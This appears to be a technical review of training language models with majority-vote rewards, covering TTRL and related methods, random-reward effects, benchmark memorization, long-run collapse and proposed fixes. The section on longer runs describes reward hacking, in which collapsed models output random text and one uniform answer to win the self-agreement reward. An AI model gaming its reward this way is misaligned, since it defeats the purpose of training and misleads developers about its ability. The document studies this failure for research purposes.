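Huang and colleagues collected their majority answers before training, so the model learned only from votes among its original answers. Reinforcement learning can take a new vote at every step, and the votes may improve as the model does. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on benchmark questions without using the correct answers. Mathematics scores rose steeply, in one comparison almost as much as with true labels. Other researchers soon found that random rewards could produce most of that rise in one of the same models, which makes it hard to tell what the votes contribute.

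### One question, eight answers

For each question, the model writes N solutions, and the training program extracts the final answer from each. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. The *majority-vote reward* is 1 for a solution that reaches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. The program then updates the model, and the updated model writes the next set of solutions. Zuo and colleagues counted votes over 64 solutions and trained on 32 of them to save computation.

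For the update they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the others for the same question. The *advantage* of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Solutions with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less so, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

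A question from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, asks for how many integers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Suppose eight solutions give these answers:

| Answer | Number of solutions | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5, 6 and 12 | 1 each | 0 | −0.77 |

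The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The calculation never uses the correct answer. If all eight solutions agreed, every advantage would be zero and the question would not change the model.

### Scores before and after training

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark and then tested it on the same questions. AIME 2024 and AMC are sets of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the percentage of individual answers that were correct before and after training.

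| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
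| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there is from about four correct answers to about twelve.

Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, and its accuracy during training rose only slightly above that of the model trained on votes. Both models were trained on the test questions, so this comparison is little evidence of how they would perform on new questions. In a separate test, they trained the model on one benchmark, and it improved on all the others they tested.

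The trained model also did better than the votes it started from. Before training, a majority vote among 64 of its solutions was right on 66.4% of MATH-500. A model that had only learned to give its original majority answer would have scored the same, but after training, single answers were right on 83.4%. The accuracy of the vote also rose, to 85.2%. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) cite this figure as a puzzle in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, because a vote on one question cannot reveal an answer that the model rarely gives.

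Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those of middle difficulty. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072-token limit. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. A model that does worse on the easiest problems is probably rambling or failing to state its answer in the expected form, and majority-vote rewards favor solutions that avoid both faults. Accuracy rose by 16.8 points on the hardest problems, where mathematical knowledge matters more, compared with 45.4 points on the easiest.

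### Why a wrong vote may do little harm

When a pseudo-label is wrong, solutions that match it receive 1 instead of 0, and correct solutions receive 0 instead of 1. All other solutions are wrong and correctly receive 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its pseudo-labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were, because its wrong answers were so varied. Its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total.

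The 92% reward accuracy makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose the eight answers to the question about 2²⁴ were 8 twice and six other wrong numbers once each. Six of the eight rewards would be right. But the advantage would be +1.73 for each 8 and −0.58 for each of the others, so the update would make one wrong answer more probable and the other six less probable. With the true label, all the rewards and advantages would be zero, and the question would have no effect on the update. The accuracy of the rewards therefore does not explain why training helps.

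Wilson and colleagues look for the explanation in the whole batch of questions. Each training step adds up the updates for many questions (256 in their main experiment) and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. They estimate that a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. The updates that true labels would produce partly share a direction, so their sum eventually grows in proportion to the number of questions, B. The errors that wrong votes introduce point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only as √B.

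They tested this on five Qwen and Llama models by measuring the cosine of the angle between the update from votes and the update that true labels would have produced. The cosine is 1 when the two updates point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. After correcting for the limited number of questions, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, for every model. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimated that the combined update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them.

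Errors in the rewards cancel only if they are unrelated. Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20% of the true rewards at random in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the direction of the update did not change. When they instead reversed the same share by choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine between the update and the correct direction fell to 0.29. At 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. A misconception that affects many questions could have a similar effect, and so could training repeatedly on the same questions, as Zuo and colleagues did for 80 episodes on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

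*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the kind of wrong labels that votes produce by replacing some of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% of the true answers did little harm in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse at 50%. On mathematics, the Llama model earned nearly the same reward during training however many labels were wrong, which indicates that it was learning the wrong answers.

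### Other kinds of agreement

TTRL needs answers that a program can match exactly. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) presents entropy-minimized policy optimization (EMPO), which groups answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "the French capital" can count as the same answer. Each answer's reward is the fraction of all answers that fall in its group. In the first example with eight solutions, the rewards would be 3/8 for a 7, 2/8 for an 8 and 1/8 for each of the others, with advantages of +1.15, 0 and −1.15. EMPO would therefore neither reinforce nor penalize the second most common answer, whereas TTRL penalizes it as much as the rare ones.

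According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), EMPO groups mathematical answers using text patterns and free-form answers using a separate language model. EMPO also skips questions on which the answers are nearly unanimous or too scattered. Skipping questions with nearly unanimous answers is meant to keep the model from earning the reward by becoming more confident in frequent wrong answers without reasoning carefully, a problem the EMPO paper raises.

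Co-Reward, which *Co-rewarding* (2025) calls Co-rewarding-I, asks each question in two wordings and uses the majority answer to one as the pseudo-label for the other. If the majority answer to the question about 2²⁴ is 7 but the majority answer to a rephrased version is 8, solutions to the original are rewarded for answering 8. Answers that depend on the wording are therefore harder to reinforce, but a mistake that appears in both wordings still earns the full reward. Co-Reward is the only one of the three variants that compares answers to different prompts, which amounts to training on a paraphrase check.

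Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, introduce CoVo, a method that rewards agreement within the reasoning. CoVo measures how strongly each intermediate stage of a solution already points to that solution's final answer, and how much the reasoning wavers toward answers from other solutions. Correct solutions tend to converge early and waver little, so CoVo rewards that pattern, with a bonus for exploring varied solutions. Zhang and colleagues report that CoVo matches or outperforms reinforcement learning with true answers, and that the accuracy of its rewards was more stable during training than that of majority-vote rewards.

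### Random rewards on Qwen models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much the votes matter by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with progressively worse rewards. They trained the model on a separate set of problems and tested it on MATH-500, where it initially scored 49.4%. Unlike Zuo and colleagues, they took the votes once, before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Change on MATH-500, in points |
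|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's original majority answer | +27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Nothing: each solution had a 50% chance | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers may work partly because many of them come from mostly sound reasoning, and because a solution must state a readable answer to be rewarded. Gains from random rewards are harder to explain, since the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute these gains to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a probability.

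*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20% in either direction. Once a word fragment's probability has fallen by more than 20%, only upward pushes count, and once it has risen by more than 20%, only downward pushes count. A fragment that starts at 0.85 can fall below its lower limit of 0.68 but can't exceed its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability is greater than 1. Random pushes therefore raise its probability on average, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

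For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this included writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its solutions before training, and those solutions were correct much more often than the rest. Random rewards eventually raised the share to over 95%. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. The researchers also raised the model's accuracy to 64.4% without training, by making each solution begin with a sentence that announced the use of Python.

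*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives further evidence that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has. The study compared random rewards with rewards based on true answers, using versions of a model saved at different points in its development. Early versions barely improved even with true answers. Versions from later in pretraining improved with true answers but not much with random rewards. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only with versions from mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining.

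### Memorized benchmarks

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for the effect of random rewards: the model had already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
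| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. It could complete all three mathematics benchmarks that Zuo and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorization in Qwen3.

They then generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorized, and rewarded answers for being close to the correct value. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

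This experiment does not fully separate memory from skill. The long arithmetic problems are new, but they are also a different kind of task from competition problems, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open. Besides clipping and memorization, it lists a third explanation, that random rewards help models that are already strong. This explanation draws on work that found that clipping had too small an effect to matter and that models outside the Qwen family improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

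Low starting scores can also exaggerate the gains from training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues. Most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the developers or standardized evaluations had found, and some of the trained models scored below the properly measured baseline. In such cases, a better prompt or more careful extraction of the answers would have achieved as much as training. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score considerably.

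### What the votes contribute

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only 5.7 points more from majority-vote rewards than from random rewards. A gain of this size on this model is not evidence that the model learned any mathematics from majority-vote rewards, though they may work differently from random rewards.

Models that do not benefit from random rewards provide a better test. Zuo and colleagues tried seven non-Qwen models, and all improved on MATH-500, by 1.3 to 17.7 points. But when Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen and often failed on Llama and OLMo2, another open model family. The set-ups differed, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% in one study and 48.6% in the other. In Shao and colleagues' training runs, OLMo2 improved substantially only when it was rewarded for correct answers.

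The advantage of true labels is also clearer on newer questions. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from true labels and 10.2 from random rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than any of the models tested, true labels had a clear lead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues did not use an ordinary majority-vote reward on their new arithmetic problems, so their experiment does not show how well votes would have done there.

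Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems with rewards based on either majority votes or true labels, then tested it on MATH-500, which had almost no problems in common with the training set. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers had risen by 23.7 points with vote rewards and 26.2 with true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on votes mostly made the model give its majority answer more often, which is called *sharpening*. It also corrected a few majority answers on problems the model had not trained on, but training on true labels corrected many more.

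Similar updates at each step therefore did not lead to equally good models. Wilson and colleagues found that doubling the number of questions per step did not close the gap, so errors that failed to cancel within a step are probably not the cause. They also found that errors from successive steps were slightly correlated and built up a little faster than unrelated errors would. The test covers one model from a family that also benefits from random rewards, and MATH-500 may have been in the model's pretraining data. Votes seem to carry useful information in these experiments, but they do not replace true labels.

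### Which questions allow a vote

Majority voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to compare. Short factual answers need a second model to compare them, as in EMPO. Two good essays or two working programs may share almost no text, so counting identical texts would be useless.

Voting also works poorly when wrong answers tend to match, as they do on yes-or-no questions. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, which may be one reason TTRL helped so little on GPQA, though GPQA also requires scientific knowledge that voting cannot supply.

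*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-3B to examine how an answer's frequency relates to its correctness. Frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of medium frequency could be either, and they produced many of the wrong rewards.

Majority-vote rewards are poorly suited to questions about uncertain events, even when the answers are easy to compare. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 60%, and a model predicts rain in 60% of its samples. The reward would train it to predict rain in every sample, so a forecast based on the share of samples predicting rain would become much too confident.

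The reward also scores each question separately, so it cannot detect contradictions between answers to different questions. For example, it would reinforce answering No to both the question about the Ajay River and the one about the Salar de Arizaro, even though those answers contradict each other.

Training on votes could still reduce such contradictions indirectly, because two correct answers cannot contradict each other. If accuracy on each of two related questions rises from 60% to 80% and the errors are independent, the chance that both answers are correct rises from 36% to 64%. But where the majority answer to one question is wrong, training makes the model give that answer more often, and so contradict itself more often. Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy on separate questions, so their results do not show which effect is larger. Running Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks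 on the model before and after training would test this directly.

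## Why majority-vote training fails when run for long

Zuo and colleagues reported gains for TTRL from training on benchmarks of at most 500 questions. When other researchers trained on thousands of questions, accuracy rose at first and then fell, in some runs to zero, while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The arithmetic of voting explains why accuracy falls on some questions, but not why overall accuracy would fall to zero.

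### What more samples can correct

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers it five times. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. More samples widen the gap:

| Chance that one answer is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
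| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use the two-answer case to separate a wrong preference from bad luck in sampling. Let B be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that a vote among m samples picks the less probable answer. The vote is then wrong with probability

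U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

With five samples, V is 0.32 in both rows of the table, so U is 0.32 where the model leans toward the right answer and 0.68 where it leans toward the wrong one. With m samples, V is at most exp(−2m(p − 0.5)²), where p is the chance that one answer is right. Enough samples therefore make V negligible, but B does not depend on m. Wang and colleagues add that B generally can't be identified without outside information, because a wrong answer that wins 60 of 64 votes looks as reliable as a right one.

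Training then makes the winning answer more probable. Suppose 70% of questions are like the first row and 30% like the second, so 54% of single answers are right. If the model ends up always giving the answer that was originally most probable, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now always fails on the other 30% of questions, which it used to get right 40% of the time. With the proportions reversed, accuracy would fall from 46% to 30%.

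### Where repeated updates lead

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when these updates continue. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards for answers that a program can check.) In each round, training maximizes the average vote reward minus β times the KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the best possible result of the round is

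p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.30 would rise to 0.54, 0.76 and 0.90 over three rounds. A real update produces only part of that increase.

He et al. prove that if the same answer wins every vote and every update makes at least some minimum progress, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is right. Solutions that reach the majority answer keep the relative probabilities they had at the start, so the model can still write its solution in several ways. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* had already stated a similar result in 2025.

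To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers never changed, and their probabilities rose from between 7% and 15% to over 98% after 50 steps. But using so many samples makes this an easy test of stability. Their ordinary runs used 8 samples, among which an answer with a probability of 12% appears about once, so several answers could win the early votes.

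The theorem also predicts too mild an outcome. If the model converges on its original majority answer to every question, its accuracy will match that of a vote among the original model's answers. That is usually higher than the accuracy of a single answer, so accuracy should end on a plateau. For it to fall to zero, the majority answer must change from right to wrong on some questions.

### Longer runs on more questions

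In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward and tested it on competition problems outside the training set. After training on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from older AIME contests, it did about as well as models trained on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving. The peak was about 75% of that model's final accuracy. Training on MATH also collapsed when it ran for more than two passes through the data.

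As accuracy fell, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The collapsed model wrote essentially random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A model that answers 1 to every question always agrees with itself, so it receives the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues argue that training tends toward this solution when it is easier to learn than the mathematics. Random rewards also raise this model's scores, but they do not explain the uniform answers.

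He et al. found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Accuracy collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per question and within 220 steps with 16, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with 8 or fewer. The collapse came sooner with more samples even though they make each vote more reliable. He et al. suggest that larger votes push the model more strongly toward the majority answer.

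Adding a KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The penalty's coefficient β was 0.005, which makes the factor e^(1/β) in the paper's formula e²⁰⁰, so in theory the penalty should barely restrain training. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

They also compared the vote with four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, because each added word fragment multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with the majority vote declined more slowly, as did those trained with *self-certainty*, which rewards next-word predictions that are far from uniform.

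He et al. conclude that all such rewards eventually fail, but their own results include possible exceptions. Self-certainty remained stable with any number of samples, though it brought little improvement. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already gone through strong supervised fine-tuning, more than 80% of the vote rewards were accurate throughout training. These runs might have failed later, but the experiments do not show that they would.

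Other models collapsed much sooner, Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200 and Llama-3.1-8B by step 40. Within a family, the larger model tended to collapse first. Qwen3-4B collapsed well before Qwen3-1.7B.

### Using collapse to choose a model

He and colleagues use these differences to test which models are worth training with correct answers. The *model collapse step* is the first step of majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, every solution receives a reward of 1 when it should receive 0, so reward accuracy is zero.

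In tests on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195. Models that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which measures how much more often the untrained model succeeds in 256 attempts than in one. Finding the collapse step for all seven models also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them with correct answers.

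Seven models in two well-separated groups are a small basis for a general rule, and some of the correlation may reflect differences between model families. He and colleagues define the test by reward accuracy, which they calculate by comparing the vote rewards with the true ones, so it requires correct answers, although they say it does not. A developer without labels would need a substitute, such as the point at which nearly every solution earns the vote reward.

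### Single questions and small training sets

To see what training does to individual questions, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems. They used an entropy reward instead of a vote, so the results carry over to voting only if the two rewards work alike, as their theory implies. On 22 problems, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On two problems a wrong answer became right, and on one a right answer became wrong. On the problems that improved, the solution with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's most probable answer was not.

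Training on one problem can also change the answer to another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest reward mostly went to wrong solutions and trained the model on each one alone. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But its answers to the same two problems had also become right in the previous experiment, so greater confidence was already known to help on them. Testing on randomly selected problems would show how often wrong answers become right and how often right answers become wrong.

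Majority-vote training collapsed within 600 steps on 512 or more DAPO problems, but not on 32 or 128. When He et al. repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, training collapsed every time with 512 and never with 32. The KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They think a model trained on a few questions changes its answers to those questions without changing its general behaviour.

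Shafayat and colleagues give a related explanation for why training was stable on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. In a small set, the samples for every question soon agree and training stops changing the model, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree.

Training on small sets did no harm even when the votes were wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of 64 votes. After 100 steps of training, none of the pseudo-labels were right, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Wilson and colleagues attribute the success of imperfect votes to unrelated errors canceling out, but this cannot explain the gain when nearly every vote is wrong. Scores may have risen because the model finished more solutions in the expected form. A run with random rewards could have tested this, but He and colleagues did not include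 one.

### Does the trained model solve more problems?

He et al. also tested whether TTRL only makes the original majority answer more frequent. They compared single answers from trained models with a vote among 1,024 answers from the untrained ones.

| Model | Vote among 1,024 answers, untrained | Single answer, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

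The benchmark is labeled AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to those Zuo and colleagues reported for AMC, so the label is probably a mistake.

As on MATH-500, the trained models did more than repeat their original majority answers. He and colleagues also conclude that the models can solve a broader range of problems, but the comparison does not establish this. Suppose the original model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.2 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.3. Its majority answer is wrong, but it still solves the problem in one attempt out of five. If training makes the right answer the most frequent, first-try accuracy improves on a problem the model could already solve. A test of new ability would check whether the trained model solves problems that the original model never solves in many attempts.

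The result also contradicts the theorem, which predicts that a fully trained model scores the same as the original vote. These models scored higher, while those in the long DAPO runs scored far lower, so in both cases the answers to some questions must have changed from the original majority answer. The theorem treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them.

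### How questions influence one another

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, builds a simple model of this influence. It has N yes-or-no questions, and the log-odds of answering Yes to question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v affects every question equally. λ sets the strength of v's effect. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for a certain number or for short answers.

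With three samples per question, the vote pushes the log-odds by an average of F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of Yes. The push is toward Yes if p is above 0.5 and toward No if it is below. Averaged over many steps with step size η, the log-odds change at a rate of

(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · ⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all questions. The parameter uᵢ changes only when question i comes up, so it gets a 1/N share of the training. The shared parameter v changes with every question.

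If half the questions have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4, their pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so v does not move. If chance then moves every question slightly toward Yes, to 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. The average push is now toward Yes, so the shift grows. If the questions had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the same shift in log-odds would produce an average push toward No, which would reverse the shift. Ding shows that a small shared shift grows while the probabilities lie between about 0.21 and 0.79 and shrinks outside that range.

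Collapse therefore depends on a race. Each question becomes more certain of its own answer, which eventually stops the shared shift from growing. But with more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to become certain, so the shift has more time to grow. It overwhelms the individual answers when N exceeds roughly

ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F*/F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, F₀ is the push at the starting probabilities and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096.

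In simulations with λ = 0.1, the critical number was about 536 questions when the model gave its preferred answers a probability of 0.62 and 8,740 when it gave them 0.75. The first figure is close to the threshold in He and colleagues' experiments only by coincidence, since Ding chose λ freely. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near the initial majority's 80%. Above it, accuracy fell to 50% while the vote reward approached 1, because the model gave every question the same answer.

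Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary version collapsed more often when it trained on more questions and when its starting answers were less certain. Ding also tested a version in which no parameter could move all the answers in the same direction. This version never collapsed, but collapse returned when such a parameter was added. This is good evidence that shared parameters can cause the failure, at least in a small network.

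The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would fail. Its most detailed predictions were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that the theory predicted would be safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding attributes some of the errors to the theory treating the influence between questions as fixed, when it changes during training. He did not test a pretrained language model.

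Ding's account agrees with He and colleagues' results on training set size and starting uncertainty, since their less certain models also collapsed sooner. It fits less well with their results on the number of samples per vote. In Ding's model, more samples raise the critical number of questions and so make collapse less likely, but He and colleagues found that more samples made collapse come sooner. Their experiments measured how soon collapse came, while Ding's theory predicts whether it comes at all, so the results don't conclusively contradict the theory. Training a language model to the end while varying both the number of samples and the number of questions could settle the disagreement.

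### Correct answers that stop appearing

Majority-vote training can also make a model worse at individual questions without causing a general collapse. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem while TTRL trained three small Llama and Qwen models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% were problems that the models could initially solve but got worse at.

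Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

Early in training, the majority answer to a question often changes from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues call how often this happens the *flip rate*, and they call this early period the "extinction window". For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high but only 3.3% after the flip rate had fallen. Once the right answer stops appearing in the samples, a majority vote cannot select it. Problems that got worse rarely recovered.

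Some of this pattern follows from how the problems were chosen. The plot shows how often the right answer won the vote, but only on problems that ended up worse or had always been wrong. Among problems chosen for a bad ending, the right answer must become less frequent. The timing is more informative, because the flip rate fell before accuracy did and so could serve as a warning without knowing the correct answers.

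The figures for Llama are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points on the problems that got worse, and the only group with a large gain contained 0.2% of the problems. Average accuracy should therefore have fallen by more than 30 points, but the reported average rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Some right answers probably did disappear, but it is unclear how many.

The early flips show that He and colleagues' assumption of a stable majority fails in ordinary training. In Wang and colleagues' terms, V is large at this stage, so chance in sampling can decide which answer training reinforces. If a wrong answer wins several early votes, it can become the model's preferred answer. More samples would have prevented this mistake, but they cannot correct it once the model prefers the wrong answer. A low flip rate doesn't show whether the model has settled on a right or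 wrong answer, because the votes stabilize in the same way in both cases.

These accounts describe two different failures, and a fix for one may not work for the other. In the first, the model settles on wrong answers to individual questions. This can happen with a training set of any size and doesn't harm accuracy on other questions. In the second, the model drifts toward giving the same answer to every question. This happens only when the training set has many questions, and it can destroy accuracy on all of them.

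### Repairs that add no new information

The simplest fix is to compute the majority-vote answers once, before training, and reuse them throughout. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept training stable and performed about as well as taking new votes at every step. The stored answers can still be wrong, but a model that answers 1 to everything is rewarded only on questions whose stored answer is 1.

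Keeping the votes fixed does not prevent failure if the model also stops producing new solutions. In an extreme test, He and colleagues collected one batch of solutions to 1,024 questions and updated the model 1,024 times using those solutions. The vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. Selecting problems by how decisively the majority answer won worked, and it required no labels. The model did not collapse over three passes through this subset, and it performed about as well as a model trained with correct answers on all of DAPO. This is one of the few fixes tested over a long run. It also fits Ding's theory, in which a shared shift has less effect on questions the model answers confidently.

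Ding tried a bonus for varied answers across the batch. This stopped the small Transformer from giving every question the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the model divided the questions by a pattern unrelated to the task. The bonus is also unsuitable when most questions have the same correct answer.

Lin and colleagues' fix, TTRL-Guard, uses the history of the votes. It reduces the reward for a question while its majority answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes. If the samples for a previously contested question start to agree strongly, it skips some of that question's updates. Wang and colleagues build pairs of preferred and rejected solutions from the votes. When the vote is close, their method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the vote, which makes the updates more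 cautious. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. According to their analysis, it can reduce the harm from sampling luck but not from a wrong preference.

He et al. argue that EMPO, which uses the full set of answers instead of only the most common one, also leads to one dominant answer because it still gives more frequent answers higher rewards.

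### Repairs that add confidence, checking or labels

Other methods get more information from the model. SCOPE weights the votes by the model's confidence in each step of a solution. CoVerRL trains the model to check solutions as well as write them. Lin and colleagues compared SCOPE and CoVerRL with TTRL and TTRL-Guard. The table gives the average accuracy of single answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

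| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| TTRL | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| CoVerRL | 27.6% | 43.3% | 58.0% |
| SCOPE | 29.6% | 42.0% | 59.5% |
| TTRL-Guard | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

SCOPE helped Llama most but did slightly worse than plain TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B. TTRL-Guard scored 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than TTRL. About two-thirds of its gain on Qwen2.5-7B came from AIME 2025, where the score rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, or two or three more correct answers out of 30.

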